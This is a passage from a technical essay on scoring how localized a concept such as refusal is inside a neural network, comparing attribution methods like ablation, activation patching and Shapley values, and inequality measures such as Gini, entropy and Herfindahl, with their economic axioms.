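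Researchers should name the units behind any localization score, including how many there are and whether unused ones count. For learned features, this means giving the dictionary size and checking a second training run; for subspaces, stating the normalization. They should also report the score for at least two kinds of unit, preferably one fixed by the architecture and one found by analysis, because a disagreement between them is informative. For instance, if a concept has a high score over directions but a low one over neurons, changing the activations along one direction may be worth trying, while deleting a few neurons probably won't do much.

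## Assigning each unit its share of the concept

Once researchers have chosen their units, they need to measure each unit's share of the concept. The earlier example used the drop in refusal rate after ablating an attention head. Several other measures are possible, and they can give very different profiles for the same concept in the same network.

| Quantity | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
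|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones | How much each unit's activation differs between the sets | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Weight change | The model's weights before and after training | How far each unit's weights moved | Whether the movement matters, and anything the model could already do |
| Gradient-based attribution | Activations on two prompts, and the gradient of the output | An estimated effect for every unit at once | Effects that aren't proportional to the change in activation |
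| Ablation effect | A set of prompts and a replacement value, such as zero | The change in behaviour without the unit | Units that have backups |
| Activation patching effect | Two matched prompts | The change in output when a unit gets its activation from the other prompt | Anything the two prompts have in common |
| Shapley value | Behaviour with many different combinations of units removed | The unit's average effect over those combinations | How the units depend on each other |

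### Correlates and causes

Activation differences and weight changes are correlates. They show that a unit's activation differs when the concept is present, or that its weights have changed since training, but not that these differences affect the output. The other four quantities measure or estimate causal effects.

Suppose harmful prompts raise one neuron's activation by 9 and another's by 1. Each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the model's tendency to refuse for the first neuron and 0.81 for the second, so the neurons contribute 0.09 and 0.81. Their shares are 90 and 10 per cent when measured by activation difference, but 10 and 90 per cent when measured by causal effect. The Gini index is 0.4 in both cases, so someone who compared only this index would think the two methods agreed.

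Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between a unit's activity and its causal contribution in toy examples and artificial neural networks. The title of their paper, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, suggests that this gap can arise from what happens to the unit's signal later in the network.

Weights can mislead in a similar way. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In networks of up to 50 neurons, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution to accuracy, unless training included a penalty on large weights. They didn't test changes in weights, but those have the same problem. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, doubling all its incoming weights and halving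 all its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's behaviour.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared a correlational measure of each layer's importance with a causal estimate in four language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For the correlational measure, they recorded how much each layer's attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, had changed. For the causal estimate, they used edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, to score the connections between components of the fine-tuned model, then added up the 400 highest scores by layer.

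They summarized each profile with normalized entropy, H / ln N, which is 1 when all layers have equal shares and 0 when one layer has everything. It was between 0.40 and 0.74 for attribution and substantially higher for attention change. The layers that changed most were often not the ones with the highest attribution, which is plausible because a layer can be essential to a task without needing to change during fine-tuning.

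The difference in concentration is less convincing. Every head counts towards attention change, but only the top 400 connections count towards attribution, so a layer with many connections just below the cutoff gets a share of zero. The cutoff alone probably lowers the entropy. Li and colleagues call the components they found highly localized, but a normalized entropy of 0.74 in a 16-layer model corresponds to an effective number of about 8 layers, whereas 0.40 would correspond to about 3.

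Here too, the shares don't show how large the total is. The average change in attention, measured by KL divergence, was roughly 7 to 10 in the layers of one small Llama model and at most about 1 in a larger one.

### Measuring an effect

To ablate a unit, researchers have to replace its activation with something else. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its activation on another prompt (resample ablation). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument for resample ablation, that zeros and averages can take a model too far from activations that could actually occur.

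The choice can reverse the sign of an effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a head in the last layer of a small model that directly raised the score of the correct next token. Replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised that score further. This happened because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Without the head, the stream had a smaller norm, so LayerNorm amplified everything else in it.

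*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacement values on one scale, using pairs of true and false statements. A dose of +1 is the unit's normal activation on one statement, −1 is its activation on the other, and 0 is the midpoint. When units are ablated with zeros or averages, the dose depends on the data, so each unit can get a different dose, and this affects the shares. Suppose two units are equally important and their effects are proportional to how far the dose moves from +1. If ablation takes one of them to 0 and the other to −1, their shares will be one third and two thirds, respectively.

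Activation patching offers more control, since researchers choose the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between them finds the units that deal with the landmark, but not those that recognize an English sentence about a location. To study refusal, one might pair a harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. The profile would then cover what distinguishes the two requests and leave out anything needed for both.

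Whether a unit shows a large effect or none can also depend on the direction in which researchers copy activations. They can copy from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to see what breaks the behaviour (noising), or from the normal prompt into a corrupted run to see what restores it (denoising). If a behaviour needs both of two units, noising either one breaks it, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. If either unit is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one doesn't break it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining both directions.

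Each unit's share also depends on which output is measured. A refusal rate counts each response as a refusal or not, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can give one unit all the credit because it happens to push the model over a threshold. They generally prefer the difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. For refusal, the two tokens could be one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer.

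Patching every unit separately is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in one 70-billion-parameter model involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient,

where a is the unit's activation on the normal prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with a. Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass cover every unit.

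The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. Suppose a unit's effect stops growing once its activation reaches 1. Lowering the activation from 3 to 0 removes the whole effect, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. The estimate can also fail when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later units, because a small error in either effect can then be larger than their sum.

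Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient-based estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Their correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes, reduced the 7 per cent error to under 1 per cent, but the 69 per cent error only to 66 per cent. Anyone using a score based on gradients alone therefore needs to check at least the highest-scoring units by real patching.

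### Turning effects into shares

A unit's effect can be negative. If ablating a head makes a model refuse more often, that head was reducing refusal. Such opposition is normal in language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

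Inequality formulas assume non-negative amounts, but ablation effects can be negative. Suppose ablating four heads one at a time lowers the refusal rate by 35, 5, 5 and −25 percentage points, where the negative value means the rate rises. Dividing each effect by the total of 20 gives "shares" of 175, 25, 25 and −125 per cent. The Gini index is then 2.25, although it should never exceed 1, and entropy requires the logarithm of a negative number. The participation ratio is 0.21, which would mean that the concept occupies about a fifth of a head. If the effects had summed to zero, the shares would have been undefined.

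Researchers therefore convert the effects into non-negative numbers first, and the result depends heavily on how they do it:

| Conversion | Shares (per cent) | Gini index | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 50, 7, 7, 36 | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| Squares | 64, 1, 1, 33 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Negatives set to zero | 78, 11, 11, 0 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| Softmax of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, −0.25 | 33, 24, 24, 18 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
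| Softmax of 35, 5, 5, −25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Taking absolute values counts effects in both directions. This is reasonable if the question is how many units influence refusal, but the profile no longer shows that one of the two largest heads reduces refusal.

A unit's measured effect also depends on whether researchers take the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. A head that raises refusal by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest has an effect of 20 if absolute values are taken first, and 0 if averaging comes first. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first when they estimate effects, to avoid this cancellation, while Li and colleagues average first. The drawback of taking absolute values first is that random measurement error also turns into positive amounts.

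Squaring removes the signs too, but it also gives large effects more weight, which changes the score even when every effect is positive. For example, the earlier profile of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent becomes 94, 2, 2 and 2, and its Gini index rises from 0.45 to 0.69. Anyone comparing two studies should check whether either squares its effects, because squaring usually makes the same data look more localized.

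Setting negative effects to zero (clipping) restricts the profile to units that support the behaviour. In this example, clipping hides the second-largest effect in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem in which researchers seem to recover a model's full performance with only half of the helpful components because they left out the harmful ones.

Softmax replaces each effect x with e^x and divides by the total. Its output depends on the scale of its input, so expressing the same effects in percentage points instead of fractions raises the Gini index from 0.11 to its maximum of 0.75. It also gives a positive share to a unit with no effect. Softmax makes sense inside a network, where training adjusts the scale, but it's a poor way to convert measured effects into shares.

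Researchers can avoid the conversion by using KL divergence, which is never negative, to measure how much the model's whole output changes. But this measure also includes changes unrelated to the concept. For most purposes, absolute values seem the safest choice, provided that researchers also publish the signed effects.

### When other units compensate

Even a carefully measured ablation effect can greatly understate a unit's contribution, because other units may compensate for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.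 The total effect was usually smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for middle layers, where these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. A middle layer that directly adds 1 to the score might therefore have an ablation effect of only 0.3, the same as a final layer that adds 0.3, since no later layer can compensate for the final one.

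Dividing by 0.3 isn't enough to correct for this, because the amount of self-repair varies greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda found this variation when they ablated individual heads in several model families. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 per cent of the repair, which means that some of it doesn't involve a backup unit.

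Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied backups in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the kind of sentence described earlier that should continue with "Mary". Three heads help the model choose the right name. Ablating all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

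They also proved that measuring units one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Their own method, which requires already knowing the main heads, ablates those heads and then looks for units whose effects have grown. It ranked a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

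Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups are dormant in the intact model. In four models that judged statements true or false, they examined 81 neurons and directions downstream of the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main signal in the intact model. Ablating the main neurons removes the signal that the counterweights oppose, and this looks like a repair. The researchers selected units whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other units.

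The disagreement affects which units a profile can include. A counterweight already has a negative effect in the intact network, so taking absolute values gives it a share, but a dormant backup has an effect of zero and gets no share under any conversion.

### Redundant units and Shapley values

If either of two units, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating only one changes nothing because the other remains. Ablating both has an effect of 1. Shares can't be calculated from the single-ablation effects, because both are 0.

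Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every order in which one could add the units to a network that has none of them. Each unit gets the improvement it brings when it joins, averaged over all the orders. In the example, whichever of A and B joins first brings an improvement of 1, and the other then adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit 0.5, and these values add up to the joint effect of 1. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, which makes them a natural basis for shares.

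Now add a third unit, C, that independently contributes 0.1:

| | A | B | C | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

Single ablations give the highest index possible with three units, and assign the entire concept to the least important one.

Shapley values can't distinguish units that replace each other from units that depend on each other. If the behaviour needed both A and B, each would again get 0.5, although removing either one would now stop it. Shapley values can also be negative, so they may still need converting. Many of the combinations leave out most of the network's units, and the behaviour of what remains may reveal little about how the intact network works.

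Dixit and colleagues squared the Shapley values of the neurons in their digit-recognition networks and computed the normalized entropy, which they call an index of distributed computation. This index was lower in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons confirmed the difference, reducing accuracy to chance in the penalized networks but only to 50 per cent in the others. However, squaring treats a neuron that lowers accuracy the same as one that raises it by the same amount, and some neurons in the unpenalized networks did lower accuracy on certain digits. Squaring also loses the main advantage of Shapley values, which is that they add up to the total effect.

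They applied the same attribution method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", interchangeable blocks of which it uses only a few for each token. There are far too many orderings of 256 units to try them all, so they sampled 1,000, which still took almost nine days on one processor. Computing Shapley values for hundreds of thousands of neurons this way isn't realistic, so researchers have to use larger units or first pick a short list with a faster method. If that method tests units one at a time in the intact model, the list may leave out backup units, which matter only when other units are removed.

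## The axioms of inequality measurement, applied to a network

The formula that turns the units' shares into a score is often chosen for convenience. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the Gini index rather than entropy to measure how narrowly each attention head in an image model focuses, because the Gini index already lies between 0 and 1. Dividing entropy by its maximum would have given the same range, and that range doesn't guarantee that a measure ranks profiles sensibly.

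Economists first write down axioms, which are properties that any reasonable measure of inequality should have, and then check which formulas satisfy them. Four axioms are standard for income inequality: anonymity, the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance. Attention heads aren't much like households, so each axiom needs a new justification before anyone applies it to a network.

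Regional economists faced the same problem, having long used the Gini index to describe how industries cluster in space without stating which properties they were assuming. *What are we assuming when using inequality measures to quantify geographic concentration?* (Alonso-Villar, 2008) identifies those properties, and its approach carries over to networks quite well. Below, x is the list of the nonnegative effects of N units, before dividing by their total, and S(x) is the localization score.

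### Anonymity

Anonymity requires that S(Πx) = S(x) for every reordering Π of the units, so S depends on the sizes of the effects but not on which unit has which effect.

For incomes, the case for anonymity is partly moral, because inequality shouldn't depend on who is rich. That reason doesn't apply to attention heads, so the case for anonymity in a network has to be practical. The fifth head in layer 3 of one model usually has no counterpart in another model, but a measure that ignores the labels can still compare the two models.

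The drawback is that the score ignores where the units are. Suppose two of a model's ten layers carry a concept equally and the others carry none of it. The Gini index is 0.8 whether those two are layers 5 and 6 or layers 1 and 10. Someone who plans to retrain a short stretch of the network would much prefer layers 5 and 6. Depth also matters, since later layers may compensate for a change in layer 1.

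Under anonymity, the score also doesn't depend on what kind of unit has the effect. The 234 components counted earlier in Gemma-2-2B include both attention heads and MLP blocks, and each block contains 9,216 neurons. If a head and a block swapped effects, the score would stay the same, even though deleting a whole block is a far bigger intervention than deleting a head.

Alonso-Villar's method for regions can be applied to network components of different sizes. In her example, three regions have 30, 10 and 30 manufacturing workers, of whom 3, 2 and 5 work in chemicals. She divides each region's chemicals jobs equally among all its manufacturing workers, then measures the inequality among the seventy workers. In a network, the regions become components with 30, 10 and 30 neurons, and the jobs become the components' effects on refusal. The Gini index is 0.20 over the three components but 0.14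 over the seventy neurons. The third component has half the total effect, but the small component has more effect per neuron.

This approach needs an extra axiom that has no equivalent for incomes. Cutting a region into equal parts must leave the score unchanged if each part keeps the same proportion of chemicals jobs. This axiom would help with feature splitting. In the earlier example, splitting a feature with a 70 per cent share into seven lowered the Gini index from 0.45 to 0. If each new feature had a seventh of the old one's size, the index would have stayed at 0.45. But a learned feature has no obvious size. The method suits heads, blocks and subspaces better, because their size is easy to measure by counting neurons or dimensions.

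### The transfer principle

Suppose x_i is larger than x_j. The transfer principle requires that moving an amount a from unit i to unit j lowers S, as long as a is less than half the difference between them. (Moving more than half would make unit j the larger one.)

For example, moving 20 percentage points from the first head to the second turns the profile 70/10/10/10 into 50/30/10/10, and the Gini index falls from 0.45 to 0.35. Any sensible definition of "localized" seems to require counting this as a step towards "distributed". Of the four axioms, this one has the strongest case for applying to a network.

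The transfer principle can still be stricter than a particular task requires. Someone who can edit two heads would reach 80 per cent of the effect both before and after this transfer. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* distinguishes the strict principle from a weak one, under which a transfer to a smaller unit may leave the score unchanged but must not raise it. The weak version allows very simple measures, such as the share held by the two largest units. If only two units can be edited, that share is probably more useful than any index.

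Another relaxation, described in Mosler's *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, only requires a measure to respond to transfers from households above some income line to households below it. In a network, the line could be the smallest effect that researchers can distinguish from measurement error. The score would then not have to change when effect shifts between two units below the line, which makes sense if the difference between them is noise. The drawback is that someone has to choose the line, and the conclusion may depend on that choice.

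### Scale invariance

Scale invariance requires that S(cx) = S(x) for every positive number c. Any measure computed from shares of the total effect satisfies this, because dividing by the total removes the scale.

A good reason to accept scale invariance is that effects come in percentage points of refusal, logit differences, or KL divergence, and a score shouldn't change because someone writes 0.35 instead of 35 per cent. But this reason supports only a weaker axiom that Alonso-Villar also discusses, unit consistency, which requires that changing the units never reverses the ranking of two profiles. The variance of the raw effects satisfies unit consistency, although its value changes with the units.

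Full scale invariance has the cost, seen earlier, that a concept can count as localized even when removing the units barely changes the behaviour.

Economists disagree about scale invariance even for incomes. The main alternative is translation invariance, S(x + a) = S(x), under which giving everyone the same extra amount leaves inequality unchanged. Measures with this property are called absolute, and scale-invariant measures are called relative. Only trivial measures have both properties. Mosler recounts that the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm labelled the relative measures "rightist" and the absolute ones "leftist", and that others proposed a continuum of compromises.

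An absolute measure separates strong concepts from weak ones. The variance is 169 for effects of 35, 5, 5 and 5 points, but only 1.7 when every effect is a tenth as large. But the variance is also 169 for effects of 45, 15, 15 and 15 points, where the concept is more spread out because the smaller heads each have a third of the first head's effect instead of a seventh. A localization score should fall in this case, so translation invariance is a poor replacement.

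Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, tried another approach for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In a ring of 1,000 points, every point has two links, so the Gini index of the link counts is 0. Yet the ring is extremely sparse, because each point could have had 999 links. They therefore replaced the actual total T in the Gini formula with the largest possible total, T₁. Their index equals

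1 − T/T₁ + (T/T₁) · G,

and comes to 0.998 for the ring.

This correction is wrong for a concept in a neural network because it raises the index as the concept weakens. Suppose the effects could add up to at most 100 points. A concept whose effects are split 70/10/10/10 scores 0.73 when they total 50 points and 0.97 when they total 5. That is reasonable for graphs, where fewer links mean a sparser graph. Keeping only the last term gives 0.23 and 0.02, but then a low score could mean either a weak concept or a widely spread one. It's simpler to report the total effect next to a scale-invariant score.

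### Replication invariance

Replication invariance requires S(x, x) = S(x), and the same for any number of copies. A model in which two of four heads share a concept equally gets the same score as one in which four of eight heads do.

This property is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but a measure with a fixed range may lack it. Normalized entropy, which Li and colleagues used on models with 12 to 32 layers, lacks it. If half the layers share a concept equally, normalized entropy is 0.72 with 12 layers and 0.80 with 32. This matters little for their main result, which compares two profiles within the same model, but it would matter more for a claim that a concept is more localized in one model than in another.

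But someone who wants to edit the concept may not want replication invariance. The model with eight heads has four heads to change instead of two, and a score that stays the same doesn't reflect that the edit is twice as big.

Larger models may not resemble replicated small ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which have close matches in independently trained networks. Their number grew with network size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. Untrained networks showed no such regular growth. The paper suggests that a neuron devoted mostly to one shared feature tends to recur across networks, while neurons that mix many features mix them differently in each network.

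In an invented example, a concept is shared equally by 10 of 1,000 neurons in a small model and by 50 of 10,000 in a large one. The Gini index rises from 0.990 to 0.995, so the concept looks slightly more localized in the large model. But someone editing the concept there would have to find and change five times as many neurons. Both descriptions are correct, so publishing only the one that sounds better would be misleading.

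### Inequality and concentration

Industrial economists have argued about this conflict for decades because they want to know whether a few firms dominate a market. Hannah and Kay (1977), in *The Measurement of Concentration*, define rising concentration as an increase in large firms' control of economic activity. They point out that "large" can mean large in absolute terms or only relative to other firms.

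Their work led to a separate list of seven axioms, which Latreille and Mackley turn into student exercises in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*. One is the transfer principle under another name. Concentration must rise if customers move from a small firm to a larger one. Two others have no counterpart among the inequality axioms: concentration must fall when a firm of below-average size enters the market, and it must rise when two firms merge.

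The list also includes a rule for comparing concentration curves. A concentration curve plots cumulative market share against the number of firms, starting with the largest, whereas a Lorenz curve uses the fraction of firms and starts with the smallest. The rule requires that a market count as more concentrated than another if its concentration curve lies above the other's. Someone editing a network needs the concentration curve because it shows directly how many units carry, say, 80 per cent of the concept.

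du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, tested common measures on invented markets. Several of his examples work just as well if we read the firms as attention heads and the market shares as shares of refusal:

| Shares (per cent) | Gini index | Participation ratio | N(1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 25 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
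| Five of 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 35, 30, 20, 10, 5 | 0.32 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 35, 30, 20, 15 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 95, 5 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 80 and four of 5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 55 and nine of 5 | 0.45 | 3.1 | 5.5 |

Normalization, another common axiom for inequality measures, requires a score of 0 whenever all shares are equal. The Gini index is therefore 0 for both four and five equal heads, although a fifth head means more work for an editor. Merging the two smallest of five unequal heads lowers the index from 0.32 to 0.18, because the remaining heads are more alike. The index is 0.45 both when one of two heads has 95 per cent of the concept and when the largest of ten heads has 55 per cent. That difference matters a great deal to anyone planning to remove refusal by deleting a single head.

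The last column, N(1 − Gini), offers a partial remedy. It can serve as an effective number of units, and its reciprocal is the Rosenbluth index, one of the measures that passed du Pisanie's tests. It moves in the right direction when a fifth head is added or the two smallest merge. A published Gini index can therefore still be useful for studying concentration, provided that the researchers also published N.

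Choosing an inequality measure over a concentration measure can reverse the measured trend, as it did in a dispute that du Pisanie recounts. Fourie and Smit used the Gini index and found that concentration in South African manufacturing tended to rise from 1972 to 1982. Leach reworked the figures for 1972 to 1985 with the Rosenbluth index and found a falling trend. He also found no upward trend when he counted how many firms made up 80 per cent of each market. Hannah and Kay insisted "that inequality and concentration are not the same thing", although they wrote that the overall pattern of industrial concentration is much the same however one measures it.

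Comparisons between language models seem at least as vulnerable to this problem, because the number of units can differ by a factor of ten or more. Bajo-Rubio and Salas (2002), in *Inequality foundations of concentration measures*, showed how to separate the two influences. For a whole family of concentration measures, a change in concentration splits into a change in inequality and a change in the number of firms. The entropy version is easy to write down:

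ln(effective number) = ln N − Theil index.

In the invented example, where the concept occupies 10 of 1,000 neurons in the small model and 50 of 10,000 in the large one, ln N rises by 2.30 and the Theil index by 0.69. The logarithm of the effective number therefore rises by 1.61, which is ln 5 and matches the increase from 10 to 50 neurons. Reporting both terms shows that the concept occupies a smaller fraction of the large model but more neurons.

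### Six criteria that reduce to three

In machine learning, the best-known argument for the Gini index is the finding by Hurley and Rickard that it alone, of fifteen measures, meets these six criteria:

| Criterion | Formal requirement |
|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving an amount from a larger unit to a smaller one, by less than half their difference, lowers S |
| Scaling | S(ax) = S(x) for a > 0 |
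| Rising Tide | S(x + a) < S(x) for a > 0, unless all units are equal |
| Cloning | S(x, x) = S(x), and the same for more copies |
| Bill Gates | Once a unit is large enough, making it still larger raises S |
| Babies | S(x, 0) > S(x) |

Hurley and Rickard's Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning criteria are the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance. They also assume anonymity. The Hoyer measure, which came second to the Gini index, failed only Cloning, and they admit that the need for Cloning is arguable in some applications. When the number of units is fixed, they consider the two measures equally good.

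The six criteria overlap, so a measure that satisfies all of them has passed fewer than six independent tests. Hurley and Rickard prove that the Bill Gates criterion follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. Moving the same fraction of the effect from every other unit to the largest one raises the score, because these are reverse Robin Hood transfers. Rescaling the list until the other units return to their original values leaves the score unchanged. After both steps, only the largest unit has grown, and the score is higher than it was at the start.

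They also prove that Babies follows from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. With two units whose effects are 3 and 1, the proof goes like this:

1. Make three copies: 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. By Cloning, the score is unchanged.
2. Move everything in the last copy to the other two, in proportion to their sizes: 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0. These are reverse Robin Hood transfers, so the score rises.
3. Multiply by two thirds: 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0. By Scaling, the score is unchanged.
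4. This is two copies of 3, 1, 0. By Cloning, that shorter list has the same score, which is higher than the score of 3, 1.

Rising Tide follows as well, although the paper treats it as a separate criterion. Add a constant a to each of N units whose effects have total T and mean m, then rescale so that the total is T again. Each effect becomes

(x_i + a) · T / (T + Na) = (1 − λ)x_i + λm, where λ = Na / (T + Na).

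So every unit moves the same fraction λ of the way towards the mean. Units above the mean lose effect and units below it gain the same total amount, and none crosses the mean. Mosler notes that such a change can be broken into a finite number of transfers between pairs of units. The Robin Hood axiom implies that each transfer lowers the score, and the Scaling axiom implies that the rescaling doesn't change it.

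One of the industrial economists' axioms uses nearly the same operation. It requires concentration to fall when customers switch brands at random. In Latreille and Mackley's exercise, firms with sales of 4,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 500 each lose 30 per cent of their customers, who spread equally over the other three firms. Sales become 3,400, 2,800, 2,500 and 1,300, so each firm's sales have moved exactly 40 per cent of the way to the mean of 2,500.

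The six criteria therefore reduce to three, and any measure with the four basic properties meets them all. The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen candidates to do so, but that result is due more to the choice of candidates than to the index itself. The Theil index would also have passed if it had been included.

Hurley and Rickard's results are also wrong about ℓ2/ℓ1, the square root of the sum of squares divided by the plain sum. They report that this measure fails Rising Tide, but their proof contains an algebra mistake. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each of the effects 1, 3 and 5 lowers the measure from 0.657 to 0.637, as Rising Tide requires. The correct algebra reduces to the condition (Σx)² < NΣx², which holds unless all the units have equal effects.

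This correction matters for neural networks because the square of ℓ2/ℓ1 is Σp², the reciprocal of the participation ratio. With the correction, ℓ2/ℓ1 fails only Cloning and Babies, the two criteria that involve changing the number of units. Σp² is also the Herfindahl-Hirschman index used in industrial economics, which passed all of du Pisanie's tests. Someone counting units for an edit may therefore need a measure that fails some of the criteria in Hurley and Rickard's table.

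### Probe accuracies and inactive units

Because of Rising Tide, any constant amount included in every unit's value lowers the score. Suppose researchers train a probe on each of ten layers to detect deception in a balanced set of true and false statements. Nine probes reach 55 per cent accuracy and one reaches 95. The Gini index of these accuracies is 0.06, which suggests an almost perfectly even distribution. Guessing would give 50 per cent, however, and subtracting that from each accuracy leaves nine 5s and a 45, which have an index of 0.40.

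Subtracting chance is clearly better than leaving it in, but the result still depends on the scale used for accuracy. One could also convert each accuracy into the information that the probe's answer gives about the label. If both kinds of error are equally common, 55 per cent accuracy gives 0.007 bits and 95 per cent gives 0.71 bits, and the Gini index rises to 0.82. The same ten probes have now produced Gini indices of 0.06, 0.40 and 0.82. None of these figures describes how the concept is divided among layers, because accuracies don't add up to a total. Ten probes with 95 per cent accuracy might all be reading the same information as it passes through the residual stream.

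The Babies axiom is harder to accept as a general rule. If 50 of 100 units share a concept equally, the Gini index is 0.50. Adding 900 units that have no effect on the concept raises the index to 0.95, even though the same 50 units still share the concept and an editor would still have to change them.

The rule also conflicts with the industrial economists' axiom about entry, which requires the score to fall when a unit with a tiny share is added. A continuous measure that meets this requirement can't rise when a unit with no share is added. No continuous measure can therefore satisfy both, and researchers have to choose the one that suits their purpose.

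The Babies axiom has some merit when the question is how much of a network an edit would touch. Deleting 50 units out of 100 removes half of them, while deleting 50 out of 1,000 removes a twentieth, which will often do less damage to other abilities. This argument works only if the 900 extra units do something useful. Dead features in a large autoencoder dictionary raise the Gini index as much as working neurons do, but they don't make the model safer to edit. If researchers publish N, readers can avoid this problem by computing N(1 − Gini), which is 50 in both examples.

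## Gini, entropy and Theil measures compared

The axioms rule out some popular formulas but leave several. The table lists the main ones, with their values for the four attention heads that carry 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of refusal. In the table, p is a unit's share and N is the number of units.

| Measure | Formula | Range | 70/10/10/10 | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Sum of the gaps between all pairs of shares, divided by N | 0 to 1 − 1/N | 0.45 | How far apart two units' shares typically are |
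| Entropy, H | −Σ p ln p | 0 to ln N | 0.94 | Uncertainty about which unit a random piece of the effect comes from |
| Normalized entropy, reversed | 1 − H/ln N | 0 to 1 | 0.32 | Fraction of the maximum entropy that is missing |
| Theil index | ln N − H | 0 to ln N | 0.45 | Amount of entropy that is missing |
| Mean log deviation | −(1/N) Σ ln(Np) | 0 upwards, no limit | 0.43 | How far a typical unit falls short of an equal share, on a log scale |
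| Half the squared coefficient of variation | (N Σp² − 1)/2 | 0 to (N − 1)/2 | 0.54 | Variance of the shares relative to their mean |
| Atkinson index, ε = ½ | 1 − (Σ√p)²/N | 0 to 1 − 1/N | 0.20 | See below |
| Hoyer measure | (√N − 1/√Σp²)/(√N − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0.61 | Sum of squares, rescaled |
| Sum of squared shares | Σp² | 1/N to 1 | 0.52 | Chance that two random pieces of the effect come from the same unit |
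| Top-k share | Sum of the k largest shares | k/N to 1 | 0.70 for k = 1 | How much of the effect an edit to k units could reach |

Only entropy falls as a concept becomes more localized. The values can't be compared down the column, since 0.20 and 0.61 describe the same four heads.

The Atkinson index has a parameter ε, which economists call inequality aversion. They interpret the index as the fraction of total income that a society could give up without losing welfare if it shared the rest equally. This interpretation does not apply to a neural network, because attention heads have no welfare.

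### The generalized entropy family

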